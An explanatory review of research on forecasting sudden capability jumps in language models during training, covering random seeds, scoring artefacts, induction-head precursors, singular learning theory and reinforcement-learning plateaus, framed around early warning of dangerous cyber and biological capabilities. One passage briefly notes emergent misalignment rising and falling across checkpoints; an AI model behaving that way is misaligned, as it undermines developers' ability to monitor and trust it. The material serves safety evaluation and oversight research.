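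Baherwani and colleagues found that within one task, performance on different prompts jumps at different training steps. In the 410-million-parameter models, the attention heads important for any two copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but far from completely. They suspect that a model may learn an algorithm all at once but learn separately when to apply it. A score averaged over many prompts would then rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

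All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for larger models and more sophisticated capabilities.

### One recipe, two outcomes

The effect of the seed is easier to see with hundreds of runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained one network of each size might well have reported a sudden new ability, and the size at which it appeared would have depended partly on the seed.

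Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished open model. They made 80 versions, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each one on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most versions scored close to zero on the exam. Above 20 percent, all of them scored at least about 25 percent, the level of random guessing. At 10 percent, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25 percent or above.

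The groups differed mainly in whether they followed the answer format. The failing models scored below random guessing because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. A sudden rise in a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge could likewise mean only that the model has learned to answer in the required format.

The two groups remained when the team measured loss on the exam answers instead of accuracy, so a harsh scoring rule did not create them. The split did not appear in pretraining loss, the quantity developers forecast best, whose distribution across the same models had a single smooth peak.

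These experiments compare finished networks, so they can't show how abruptly any one network changed during training. They matter for warnings because a frontier developer trains once, and the result depends partly on chance. Smaller trial runs could at best estimate how likely a capability is to appear. In both studies larger models succeeded more reliably, so chance should matter little for skills a model can easily learn. It could still matter a lot for skills the model can barely learn, and a capability that no model has shown before may be one of those.

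### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The idea that many abruptly learned skills can add up to a smooth loss curve has a precise form, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The network learns the skills, or quanta, in order of frequency, and the frequency of the $k$-th is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some positive number $\alpha$. Learning a skill lowers the loss on the examples that need it from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ skills the average loss is

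$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. This is a power law, the same kind of curve as a scaling law, although every step in it is a jump.

If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the first skill takes $T$ steps, then the $n$-th takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill arrives after $25T$ steps and the eleventh after $29T$, which is 14 percent later. The hundredth arrives after $631T$ steps, and the hundred-and-first arrives only 1.4 percent later. New skills therefore arrive closer together relative to the length of the run so far, and their sum looks smoother as training continues.

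Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the total loss fell smoothly.

In a comparison of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single skill. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. That interpretation assumes that separate skills exist, and the comparison is between model sizes, not between steps of one training run.

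Later theory has weakened the idea that networks learn one skill at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of skills from assumptions about the data, but in its model a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, so the model is weakest at predicting timing within a run.

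### A plateau followed by a slope

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on broad abilities within single training runs in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese.

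Performance on eight of the benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, improved from the beginning. On the other four, two exams and two sets of math word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually as the loss kept falling. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve. On the exams, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice followed the same pattern as its accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the flat part.

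Performance that stays flat and then climbs gradually is much better for a developer than a jump, because the start of the climb is a warning and the rest of it gives the developer time to respond. The loss threshold could also help predict when the climb will start. But Du and colleagues fitted that threshold for a fixed corpus, tokeniser and architecture, and someone has to train a model past it to find out where it is.

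The exams combine thousands of questions that draw on different knowledge, so the quantization model would predict a gradual rise in scores. But a dangerous capability, such as carrying out an attack, may require every one of its component skills. It would then become possible only when the AI learned the last one, so a jump in that skill would cause a jump in the capability.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a test that fits this situation, the bottleneck assessment. Experts identify which missing ability still prevents a model from enabling serious harm, and evaluators test for it. If the experts are right, the developer also knows which skill to watch during training. But the usual example is practical laboratory skill, which is itself broad enough to grow gradually.

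### Twenty steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress on a ten-token answer look like a jump, distorts longer tasks even more. The general formula comes from the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each of $L$ steps right with probability $p$, regardless of the others, it completes the whole task with probability $p^L$. For a task of 20 steps:

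| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17.0 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 67% |

Suppose accuracy per step rises at a constant rate from 0.80 to 0.98 over a training run. Success on the whole task passes 10 percent about halfway through the run and 50 percent about nine tenths of the way through. That rise is steep, but it takes two fifths of the run, which is too long to count as a jump if a jump must happen within a small fraction of training. It would still look like a jump to a developer who tested only a few checkpoints or made only a few attempts at each. If the true success rate is 1.2 percent, there is an 89 percent chance that ten attempts will all fail.

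Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in the GPT-3 family. On arithmetic problems, the smaller models appeared to fail completely and the largest to succeed. When the team counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test problems, the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. These results compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't rule out jumps within a training run.

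All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't explain every jump across model sizes. Wei and colleagues had already shown three BIG-Bench tasks where performance still rose sharply under scoring rules that give partial credit. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a smooth score may be the wrong measure. On a word-unscrambling task, the number of edits needed to correct the model's answer fell steadily with model size at first, then levelled off. It was also a poor guide to whether the answer was exactly right, which is usually what people want to know. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, finds that continuous measures remove some jumps but not others. Zhao, Du and Baherwani all report breaks on continuous measures.

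The formula $p^L$ also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) collects evidence that errors are correlated and that a small share of tokens, about 9 percent by one measure, largely determines success on a task. If errors were perfectly correlated, so that each attempt got either every step right or every step wrong, success on the 20-step task would rise only from 80 to 98 percent. Real tasks fall between independence and perfect correlation, and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

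The strict score is the right measure of danger, because an intrusion that fails at step 19 has still failed. Accuracy per step is more useful for forecasting. A developer who saw it rise from 0.85 to 0.90 while the strict score was still low could estimate when the model would start to succeed at the whole task. This works only if the test records each step separately and the steps are similarly difficult. If one step is much harder than the rest, the developer would need to track accuracy on that step, which could still jump.

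### Abilities that come and go

A jump can also reverse. In May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that language models switch abruptly back and forth during training between ways of answering the same question. They studied public checkpoints of OLMo 3 and of Apertus, another open family, with up to 70 billion parameters.

One of their tests shows the model a few subtractions and additions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chose correctly 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Each change took less than 1 percent of the training up to that point. Similar switches appeared in tests of whether a model chooses what is true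 over what merely sounds true, and of whether it avoids an intuitive but wrong answer.

The obvious explanations don't account for the swings. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, including mathematical word problems, rose smoothly through the same checkpoints. A single extra training step hardly changed the answers, even with a large learning rate, so the model was not simply oversensitive to small updates. Averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

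Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued training from one checkpoint on data from stretches that had favoured one method or the other, and the model settled on the method that the data favoured.

The test sets two habits against each other, and the change was in which one prevailed. The model probably did not forget how to subtract and then relearn it. The test may also exaggerate the change, because a modest shift in the balance between the habits can reverse every answer at once. The team plotted probabilities as well as accuracy, which only partly guards against this.

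Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who relies on occasional tests. A clean or alarming result at one checkpoint might not hold 20 billion tokens later. Emergent misalignment was just as erratic. When the team trained successive checkpoints further on insecure code, its strength rose and fell suddenly from one checkpoint to another.

These reversals don't occur in the solvable models' staircases. Under gradient flow on unchanging data, the loss can only fall, and a linear-attention network that has learned a direction keeps it. Wen and colleagues conclude that no simple phase-transition model will describe pretraining.

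### Scores from real frontier runs

The best evidence would be dangerous-capability scores plotted across the checkpoints of a frontier run. Developers have at least some of this data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions safety evaluations throughout training but gives results for the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic tested several snapshots and based its decision on the release candidates and on trends during training.

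Outside evaluators see even less of a run. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. Its experts talked to both, but it ran its question-and-answer tests only on the later one. That checkpoint scored 52 percent on a test of practical virology, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. Without a score for the earlier checkpoint, the results don't show whether the ability was recent.

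Few public scores allow such a comparison, so it is unknown whether these capabilities rise in a jump, in a slope after a plateau, or steadily from the start, and whether another seed would have changed the timing. It is also unclear how much of the rise happens in pretraining and how much in the reinforcement learning that follows.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* predicts that most capabilities will emerge less dramatically than cyber skills, because cyber operations happen entirely online and training favours abilities that are easy to check, such as coding. If that is right, cyber is the best place to look for jumps. However, the prediction is a judgement about AI progress in general rather than a measurement taken during a training run.

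The unpublished data may be hard to interpret too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning, the further training that makes it follow instructions. An ability could grow throughout pretraining but seem to appear suddenly when fine-tuning makes it usable. More thorough assessments take a few days to a couple of weeks, which limits how many checkpoints a developer can test.

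Success rates measured from few attempts are noisy. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower". Even if an earlier checkpoint had failed all ten of its attempts, the difference could be due to chance, since three successes distributed at random among the twenty attempts would all fall in the newer checkpoint's ten about one time in ten. A comparison of this size therefore could not firmly establish that the model had improved, let alone how suddenly.

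## Why do sceptics doubt that lessons from in-context learning carry over?

The case for forecasting rests mostly on in-context learning, especially induction, because developers publish so few scores from the middle of their training runs. Sceptics think induction is an unusually easy case. It forms very early, researchers already knew its two parts, and even small networks learn it, so anyone can repeat the training many times. The most damaging objection is that nobody knows the parts of most dangerous capabilities. Without knowing them, developers can't forecast a completely new capability from its mechanism, though they may still be able to forecast one that earlier models already have. The other objections mostly limit how precise or certain a forecast can be.

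### An early and harmless jump

A theory of how a model's first circuit forms may not apply to a circuit that forms much later. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, induction would almost certainly form within the first 1% of training, long before the model could help anyone attack a computer network. At that point the weights are still fairly close to their random starting values, which is where the solvable models place their first saddle. A capability that appears after 10 trillion tokens develops in a very different model, which already contains many working circuits.

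One reply is that induction is worth studying because it forms early. Researchers can train small models dozens of times, varying one setting at a time to see what affects the jump, which nobody can do with a capability that appears only in the largest models.

Attention circuits also keep changing after they form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* followed three models, including OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Most of the induction heads in the finished models had appeared within about 1 percent of training, but a fresh search for induction heads at each checkpoint found heads joining and leaving the circuit throughout the run. In one comparison, the number of OLMoE heads that attend mainly to their own position rose only from 37 to 44, even though 22 heads had lost the role and 29 had gained it. A whole capability can also fade. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia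 model, Howe saw the best induction score fall from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

This is evidence that circuits form and dissolve late in a run, which is weaker than evidence that new capabilities jump then. The sceptics are right that success with induction proves little, but their objection gives no reason why later capabilities should be impossible to forecast.

The alarm might even give more warning of capabilities that appear later in training. Howe found that the jump came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. For a frontier run with 16.8 million tokens per update and induction appearing at 2.1 billion tokens, that ratio would give about 20 updates of warning, which is useless. For a capability that appeared at 10 trillion tokens, it would give 1.6 trillion tokens of warning. But nobody has tested the ratio on any capability except induction, so this is only a reason to test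 it on others.

### Assumptions that change the answer

The solvable models of in-context regression assume linear attention, normally distributed inputs, tiny initial weights and a single task, none of which holds in a frontier run. These differences alone are a weak objection, since every theory simplifies. Forecasters should worry more that the models' conclusions can depend on a technical choice that seems minor.

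Merging the key and query matrices is such a choice. Zhang and colleagues showed that the merged and separate versions of linear attention end up with the same solution, so the finished networks behave alike. The path to that solution is completely different. Suppose the inputs vary in four directions, with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the initial weights have size 0.01. The formula for merged matrices gives one jump, after about $24\tau$. With separate matrices and one key-query pair per head, the first of four jumps comes after roughly

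$$\frac{\tau}{\lambda^2 v(0)} = \frac{\tau}{0.4^2\times 0.01} = 625\,\tau,$$

and the last direction takes 16 times as long to learn from the same starting size. A developer who relied on the merged model would expect the whole ability at a time when the more realistic network had learned almost nothing.

Theorists know about this but often merge the matrices anyway because it makes the equations much easier. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that the two forms can produce "markedly different learning trajectories" and then uses the merged one. This simplification would make a forecast of when training reaches a good solution less reliable, though it may be harmless in a proof that training eventually gets there.

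Simon and colleagues offer the fullest defence of simplified models. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging, and they point to five kinds of evidence:

- settings that researchers can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinitely wide networks, in which the mathematics simplifies
- simple laws fitted to experiments
- a growing understanding of settings such as the learning rate
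- behaviours that recur across very different networks

On this view, a solvable model can show what mechanisms to look for in a frontier model, but nobody should use it to predict when that model's capabilities will appear. Simon and colleagues also think that coarse predictions can hold even when the details are wrong. For example, physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it still describes the air in a real container. Tracking every weight of a large network looks hopeless to them, but they expect certain totals and averages to obey simple rules.

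Their best practical example is the learning rate. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so a developer who tunes a small model learns little about the right setting for a large one. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the initial weights and learning rates so that the best value stays nearly constant as width grows. Developers can then tune a small, cheap model and use the result on a large one. Simon's team admits that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

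The Muon result is another, smaller example of a qualitative conclusion that held even though an assumption behind it was strictly false. *To Use or not to Use Muon* described each attention head by one key vector, one query vector and one value weight, instead of full matrices, to make its equations tractable. Under the simplified form of Muon, this substitution changes the dynamics, so the equations don't exactly describe the original network. Simulations with the full matrices still showed all the heads learning at the same time.

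Simon and colleagues respond to the sceptics' complaint that theorists understand only very primitive objects compared with language models. They agree that building up to language models will take considerable time, but argue that "local theories" of small pieces, like the learning-rate result, are useful long before then. They say theorists still lack a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data, and a theory that captures the structure of natural data such as text. They expect progress on such problems within the next decade.

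Critics object that learning mechanics, a theory of weights and gradients, is too fine-grained to explain anything about behaviour. Its proponents reply that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. In this comparison, learning mechanics corresponds to physics, while capabilities, personality and goals belong to psychology, the level farthest from it.

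That last concession matters most for warnings, because a theory of averages leaves out details such as when one capability arrives in one run. Solvable models often predict the direction of an effect in a transformer, but usually not its numerical values. They can therefore suggest what to measure during a run, and forecasting isn't ruled out, but developers need measurements on real networks to predict the timing.

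### Capabilities with no known precursor

Howe's alarm worked because researchers already knew that induction needs a previous-token head. No comparable list of parts exists for planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. Howe concedes that a forecasting benchmark can score a proposed precursor but can't find one.

The natural reply is that interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, will find these mechanisms. Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability researchers will discover mechanisms and theorists will explain how they form during training. Some groups plan to work on warnings directly. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, lists predicting emergent capabilities during training as one of its three safety applications. The agenda is still a plan with proposed experiments.

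However, finding a precursor of a capability is harder than finding the circuit behind it. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting an induction head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the capability developed because the head formed. Heads join and leave circuits during training, so the heads in the finished circuit may not be the ones that were there when the capability appeared. Changing the training gives better evidence. Olsson's team built half of the induction mechanism into the architecture, and the ability appeared sooner, but such experiments are too expensive to run on anything but small models.

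How serious this objection is depends on whether the capability is new. If a developer's previous model already has it, researchers can search that model's checkpoints for a precursor and then watch for the same structure in the next run. This would be useful because the next model may acquire the capability much earlier, perhaps before the developer has arranged the security it needs. If no model has ever had the capability, researchers have no example to study. A developer could still watch for component skills that experts expect the capability to require, but this works only if the experts are right.

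*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* proposes modelling how things like a system's motives change over training, without analysing circuits, and using the model to predict what behaviour an untried training procedure would produce. The evidence so far comes from at least one toy setting, and the paper lists scaling to language models as the main uncertainty. For now, a truly new capability can't be forecast from its mechanism because its precursors aren't known, and more runs or better statistics would not solve that problem.

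### Learning spread through the whole network

Another way to deal with the missing precursors is to look for signs that a network is reorganising, whatever it is about to learn. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests a quantity to measure. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explains the theory for non-specialists.

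The theory describes Bayesian learning. Instead of adjusting one set of weights, an ideal Bayesian learner considers every possible set and gives more credence to those that predict the data well. Two things then decide how much credence a region of similar solutions receives: how low its loss is, and how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. If the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means a simple, forgiving solution, and a large one means that the weights have to be just right. After $n$ examples, a region with average loss $L$ has credence roughly proportional to

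$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

This can make the learner jump from one solution to another. Suppose a precise solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a crude one, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. After $n$ examples, the odds in favour of the precise solution are about $e^{0.01n}n^{-10}$. They become even at about 9,100 examples, and the precise solution's share goes from 10 to 90 percent within about 490 examples, which is about 5 percent of the data the learner has seen.

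Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent moves through the weights in small steps and can't compare distant solutions. Järviniemi describes a study of a toy network in which some of the Bayesian jumps never appeared under gradient descent. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, agreed in one discussion that the link between Bayesian transitions and those under gradient descent is not obvious, and that larger systems may have no clear plateau. A critical essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that with finite data the theory's approximations could have very large errors, perhaps exponentially large in the number of weights.

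The learning coefficient has nevertheless detected real changes in small networks. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* reports that it divided the training of a two-layer language model into distinct stages, many of which did not show in the loss. Induction developed over two of these stages. Previous-token heads began to form in the first, and the rest of the circuit followed in the second. Murfet calls training and test performance "lagging indicators", and says that in limited experience so far, measures like the learning coefficient seem to show earlier that a transition is under way. Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, said in its review of 2024 that its techniques now run on models with billions of parameters.

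In the discussion under Järviniemi's dialogue, one critic argued that the behaviours people care about are probably learned diffusely, across a large share of the weights. There might be no transition, or a huge number of tiny ones that average out into something messier. In the second case, transitions would be happening all the time, so detecting one would tell a developer very little. The critic also thought that the experiments on small transformers proved less than they seemed to, since anyone who wanted to know when those models acquired an ability could have tested for it.

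The critic offered a simpler explanation for S-shaped learning curves, which is that an ability needs several components and improves rapidly once the last of them is in place. This is essentially the mechanism in the solvable models, so someone could reject singular learning theory as a tool and still accept those models' explanation of why jumps happen.

The critic also observed that all known transitions seemed to take more than about 5 percent of training on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 894,000 updates, that means the update count at least roughly doubles between the start and end of a transition. A change that begins at update 128 and ends at update 256 looks instantaneous on a graph of the whole run, but the same doubling from update 400,000 would take almost half the run and look gradual. If the rule held generally, induction would look sudden mainly because it comes so early.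 The rule doesn't hold for every kind of change, since Wen and colleagues later saw models switch between two ways of answering within less than 1 percent of training. But new broad abilities are a different kind of change from such a switch, and they may still grow as slowly as the critic expected.

Supporters of the theory replied that they don't expect every dangerous capability to arrive in a jump, but want to start with the ones that do because those are the hardest to anticipate. They expect transitions of many sizes, with the large ones easiest to find, and accept that the programme could fail if all the transitions that matter for safety turn out to be small. To deal with many simultaneous changes, they measure the learning coefficient for only part of the weights or part of the data. One supporter also pointed to a successful prediction. In 2023 the theory suggested that training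 should include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the learning coefficient falls, and researchers then found one such stage in language models and two in transformers trained on regression.

That prediction supports the theory, but it was that a stage exists, not that a useful ability would arrive. The critic said that a notable improvement in predicting how models behave would greatly change their view, which seems the right test, and a supporter agreed that the theory had not yet delivered this. The dispute is also partly about terms. A commenter on the post that launched Timaeus asked researchers to say whether "phase transition" meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, because the second claim needs more evidence.

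It is reasonable to prioritise sudden capabilities when allocating effort, but doing so doesn't show how many dangerous capabilities are sudden. If the critic is right that most are learned diffusely, a theory of jumps will explain little about them. They would be easier to forecast in one respect, because a developer can measure a gradually growing capability while it is still weak and extend the trend. The objection is to using jumps as a guide to which capabilities matter.

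### A run that happens once

Howe could say how certain a forecast was because the method could draw on many similar runs. A frontier developer has only one run, and no version of it in which the capability was blocked. Howe lists both limitations among the reasons the method is not ready for frontier use.

If a forecaster sets the margin to the largest error seen in $n$ calibration runs, the chance that the next run falls inside it is at least $n/(n+1)$. Howe's 15 runs therefore give a 94 percent guarantee. A 90 percent guarantee needs at least nine runs, and a developer with a single earlier run can guarantee only 50 percent. These figures assume that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. A frontier run never meets that condition, because it is larger than any earlier run and usually has a different training recipe.

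Like a frontier training run, each storm happens only once, but weather forecasters know how often their forecasts are right because they pool many different storms. Physics gives them reasons to think that the same rules apply to all of them. Theory could similarly help developers pool training runs by identifying which differences between runs matter. Gradient flow already gives a reason to compare ratios of steps across runs with different learning rates. The success of learning-rate transfer suggests that some quantities can be carried from small models to large ones, if theorists find the right way to scale them.

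A developer might also pool different jumps within the same run, using skills that appear early to calibrate forecasts of later ones. That would work only if the interval between precursor and jump follows a similar rule for different skills, and Howe leaves open whether the ratio depends on the capability or the architecture. For false alarms, Howe recommends a library of blocked runs and says the recipe could in principle work at any scale. But a single blocked run at frontier scale would cost about as much as the model itself, so the library would have to consist of smaller models.

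With only one run, a developer therefore can't be certain of a sudden gain in advance, but a warning is still possible. A warning is enough to justify an extra evaluation. A developer deciding whether to halt the run would have to assume that smaller models behave like the large one, and nobody has yet tested that assumption for forecasts of this kind.

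## Can the theory cover gains that come from reinforcement learning?

Solvable models of reinforcement learning also produce a plateau followed by a jump. But the length of the plateau depends on how often the model already succeeds at the task, and pretraining theory doesn't give that success rate.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, which developers apply afterwards, the model makes its own attempts at a task, an automatic check or another model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model can learn next therefore depends on what it can already do. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* states, exploration determines what the reward function evaluates, so a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempt to learn from.

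### Two models with similar pretraining loss

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much this stage can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, which builds the index, gives slightly different scores, probably because it re-estimates the index as new results come in. Its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives 128 for the first version of GPT-4o, and it puts o3 at 147, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. On Epoch's figures, o3 scored 19 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released 11 months earlier. At the 6 points a year Epoch reports for models without reasoning training, a gain of that size would take more than three years.

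Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, according to its system card. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that o1, an earlier model of this kind, far outperformed GPT-4o in mathematics and science without much more training compute. But o3 also reasons for longer before it answers and can use tools, so the 19 points measure more than a change in the weights.

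Pretraining loss can't reflect these gains because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about proposals to pace AI development by loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. A change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may distort that comparison, but not the one between GPT-4o and o3.

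We can't tell from two releases whether the gain came suddenly during training. Across releases, it looks more like faster steady improvement than a sudden jump. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's trend on the index became about twice as steep in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, possibly because each company had scaled up reinforcement learning. Both trends were roughly straight before and after they steepened.

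Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that reinforcement learning and other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The simplest solvable case of reinforcement learning makes that idea precise, since the model can't learn unless it already succeeds occasionally.

### One behaviour that succeeds or fails

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and a single weight $\theta$ controls this probability through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Gradient flow moves $\theta$ at a rate equal to the slope, and with the unit of time chosen to absorb the learning rate,

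$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

One factor of $p$ is there because only a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed. The other comes from the logistic function, which hardly responds to $\theta$ when $p$ is near zero. Starting from $p_0$, the time to reach a success rate of one half is

$$t = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} .$$

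The time to reach 50 percent success is 108 units when the initial success rate $p_0$ is 0.01 and 1,013 units when it is 0.001. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 27 units in both cases. That is 22 percent of the total time to reach 90 percent success when $p_0 = 0.01$, but less than 3 percent when $p_0 = 0.001$. So the rarer the behaviour is at first, the more its arrival looks like a jump.

If the model instead imitated a correct answer, as in pretraining, it would follow the slope of $\ln p$, and the factor that comes from rare successes would disappear. $p$ would then grow exponentially at first, and the waiting time would depend only on the logarithm of $p_0$. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, falls between these two cases because it usually divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

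| Training method | Early growth rate of $p$ | Time to 50% from 0.01 | Time to 50% from 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the correct answer | $p$ | 5.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Expected reward, divided by the standard deviation | $p^{3/2}$ | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Expected reward | $p^2$ | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |

The times in different rows depend on the learning rates, so the ratios are the fairer comparison.

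A forecaster who knows the growth rule can easily extrapolate the slow growth. Under plain expected reward, $1/p$, the average number of attempts per success, falls in an almost straight line. Starting from 1,000, it reaches 500 at time 501. A line through those two points reaches zero at time 1,003, just before the middle of the jump at time 1,013. A forecaster who assumed exponential growth would expect the jump at about time 4,500. With GRPO, $1/\sqrt{p}$ falls in an almost straight line instead.

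This forecast requires no knowledge of the network's internals, because the small quantity that grows during the plateau is the success rate itself. However, an evaluator needs about 20,000 attempts at each checkpoint to tell a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with reasonable confidence. If the task is part of training, the run generates many of those attempts anyway.

### The same square in larger models

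The square doesn't depend on having one weight. For any network, gradient flow on the success rate gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \lVert\nabla p\rVert^2 = p^2\,\lVert\nabla \ln p\rVert^2 .$$

The time to leave a small $p$ grows like $1/p$, as long as the gradient of $\ln p$ stays at an ordinary size. If the network also lacks a circuit that the task needs, that gradient may be tiny, as it is near the saddles described in pretraining theory, and the two causes of delay then multiply.

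Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which an agent makes a series of movements and earns a reward if it ends up near a target. Let $E$ be the squared distance between its average endpoint and the target, measured in target widths, where the width includes the agent's random exploration. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -c\,E\,e^{-E/2},$$

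for some constant $c$. The exponential is proportional to the chance of hitting the target, and if $p$ stands for it, the equation becomes $dp/dt = c\,p^2\ln(1/p)$. That is nearly the same rule as for the single behaviour. If the agent starts four widths away instead of two, it takes about 46 times as long to come within a tenth of a width.

Vastola and Rajan found that the number of movements before the reward hardly affected this delay. Their result probably doesn't extend to a cyberattack with 20 necessary steps, because in their task only the sum of the movements counts, so one movement can make up for another. When every step has to be right, the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps, and the plateau grows accordingly.

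When situations varied a lot between episodes, the model's weights grew temporarily. This growth had the same effect as extra exploration and cut the learning time from exponential to polynomial. Varied training tasks might shorten plateaus in language models in a similar way, but this model is far simpler than a language model.

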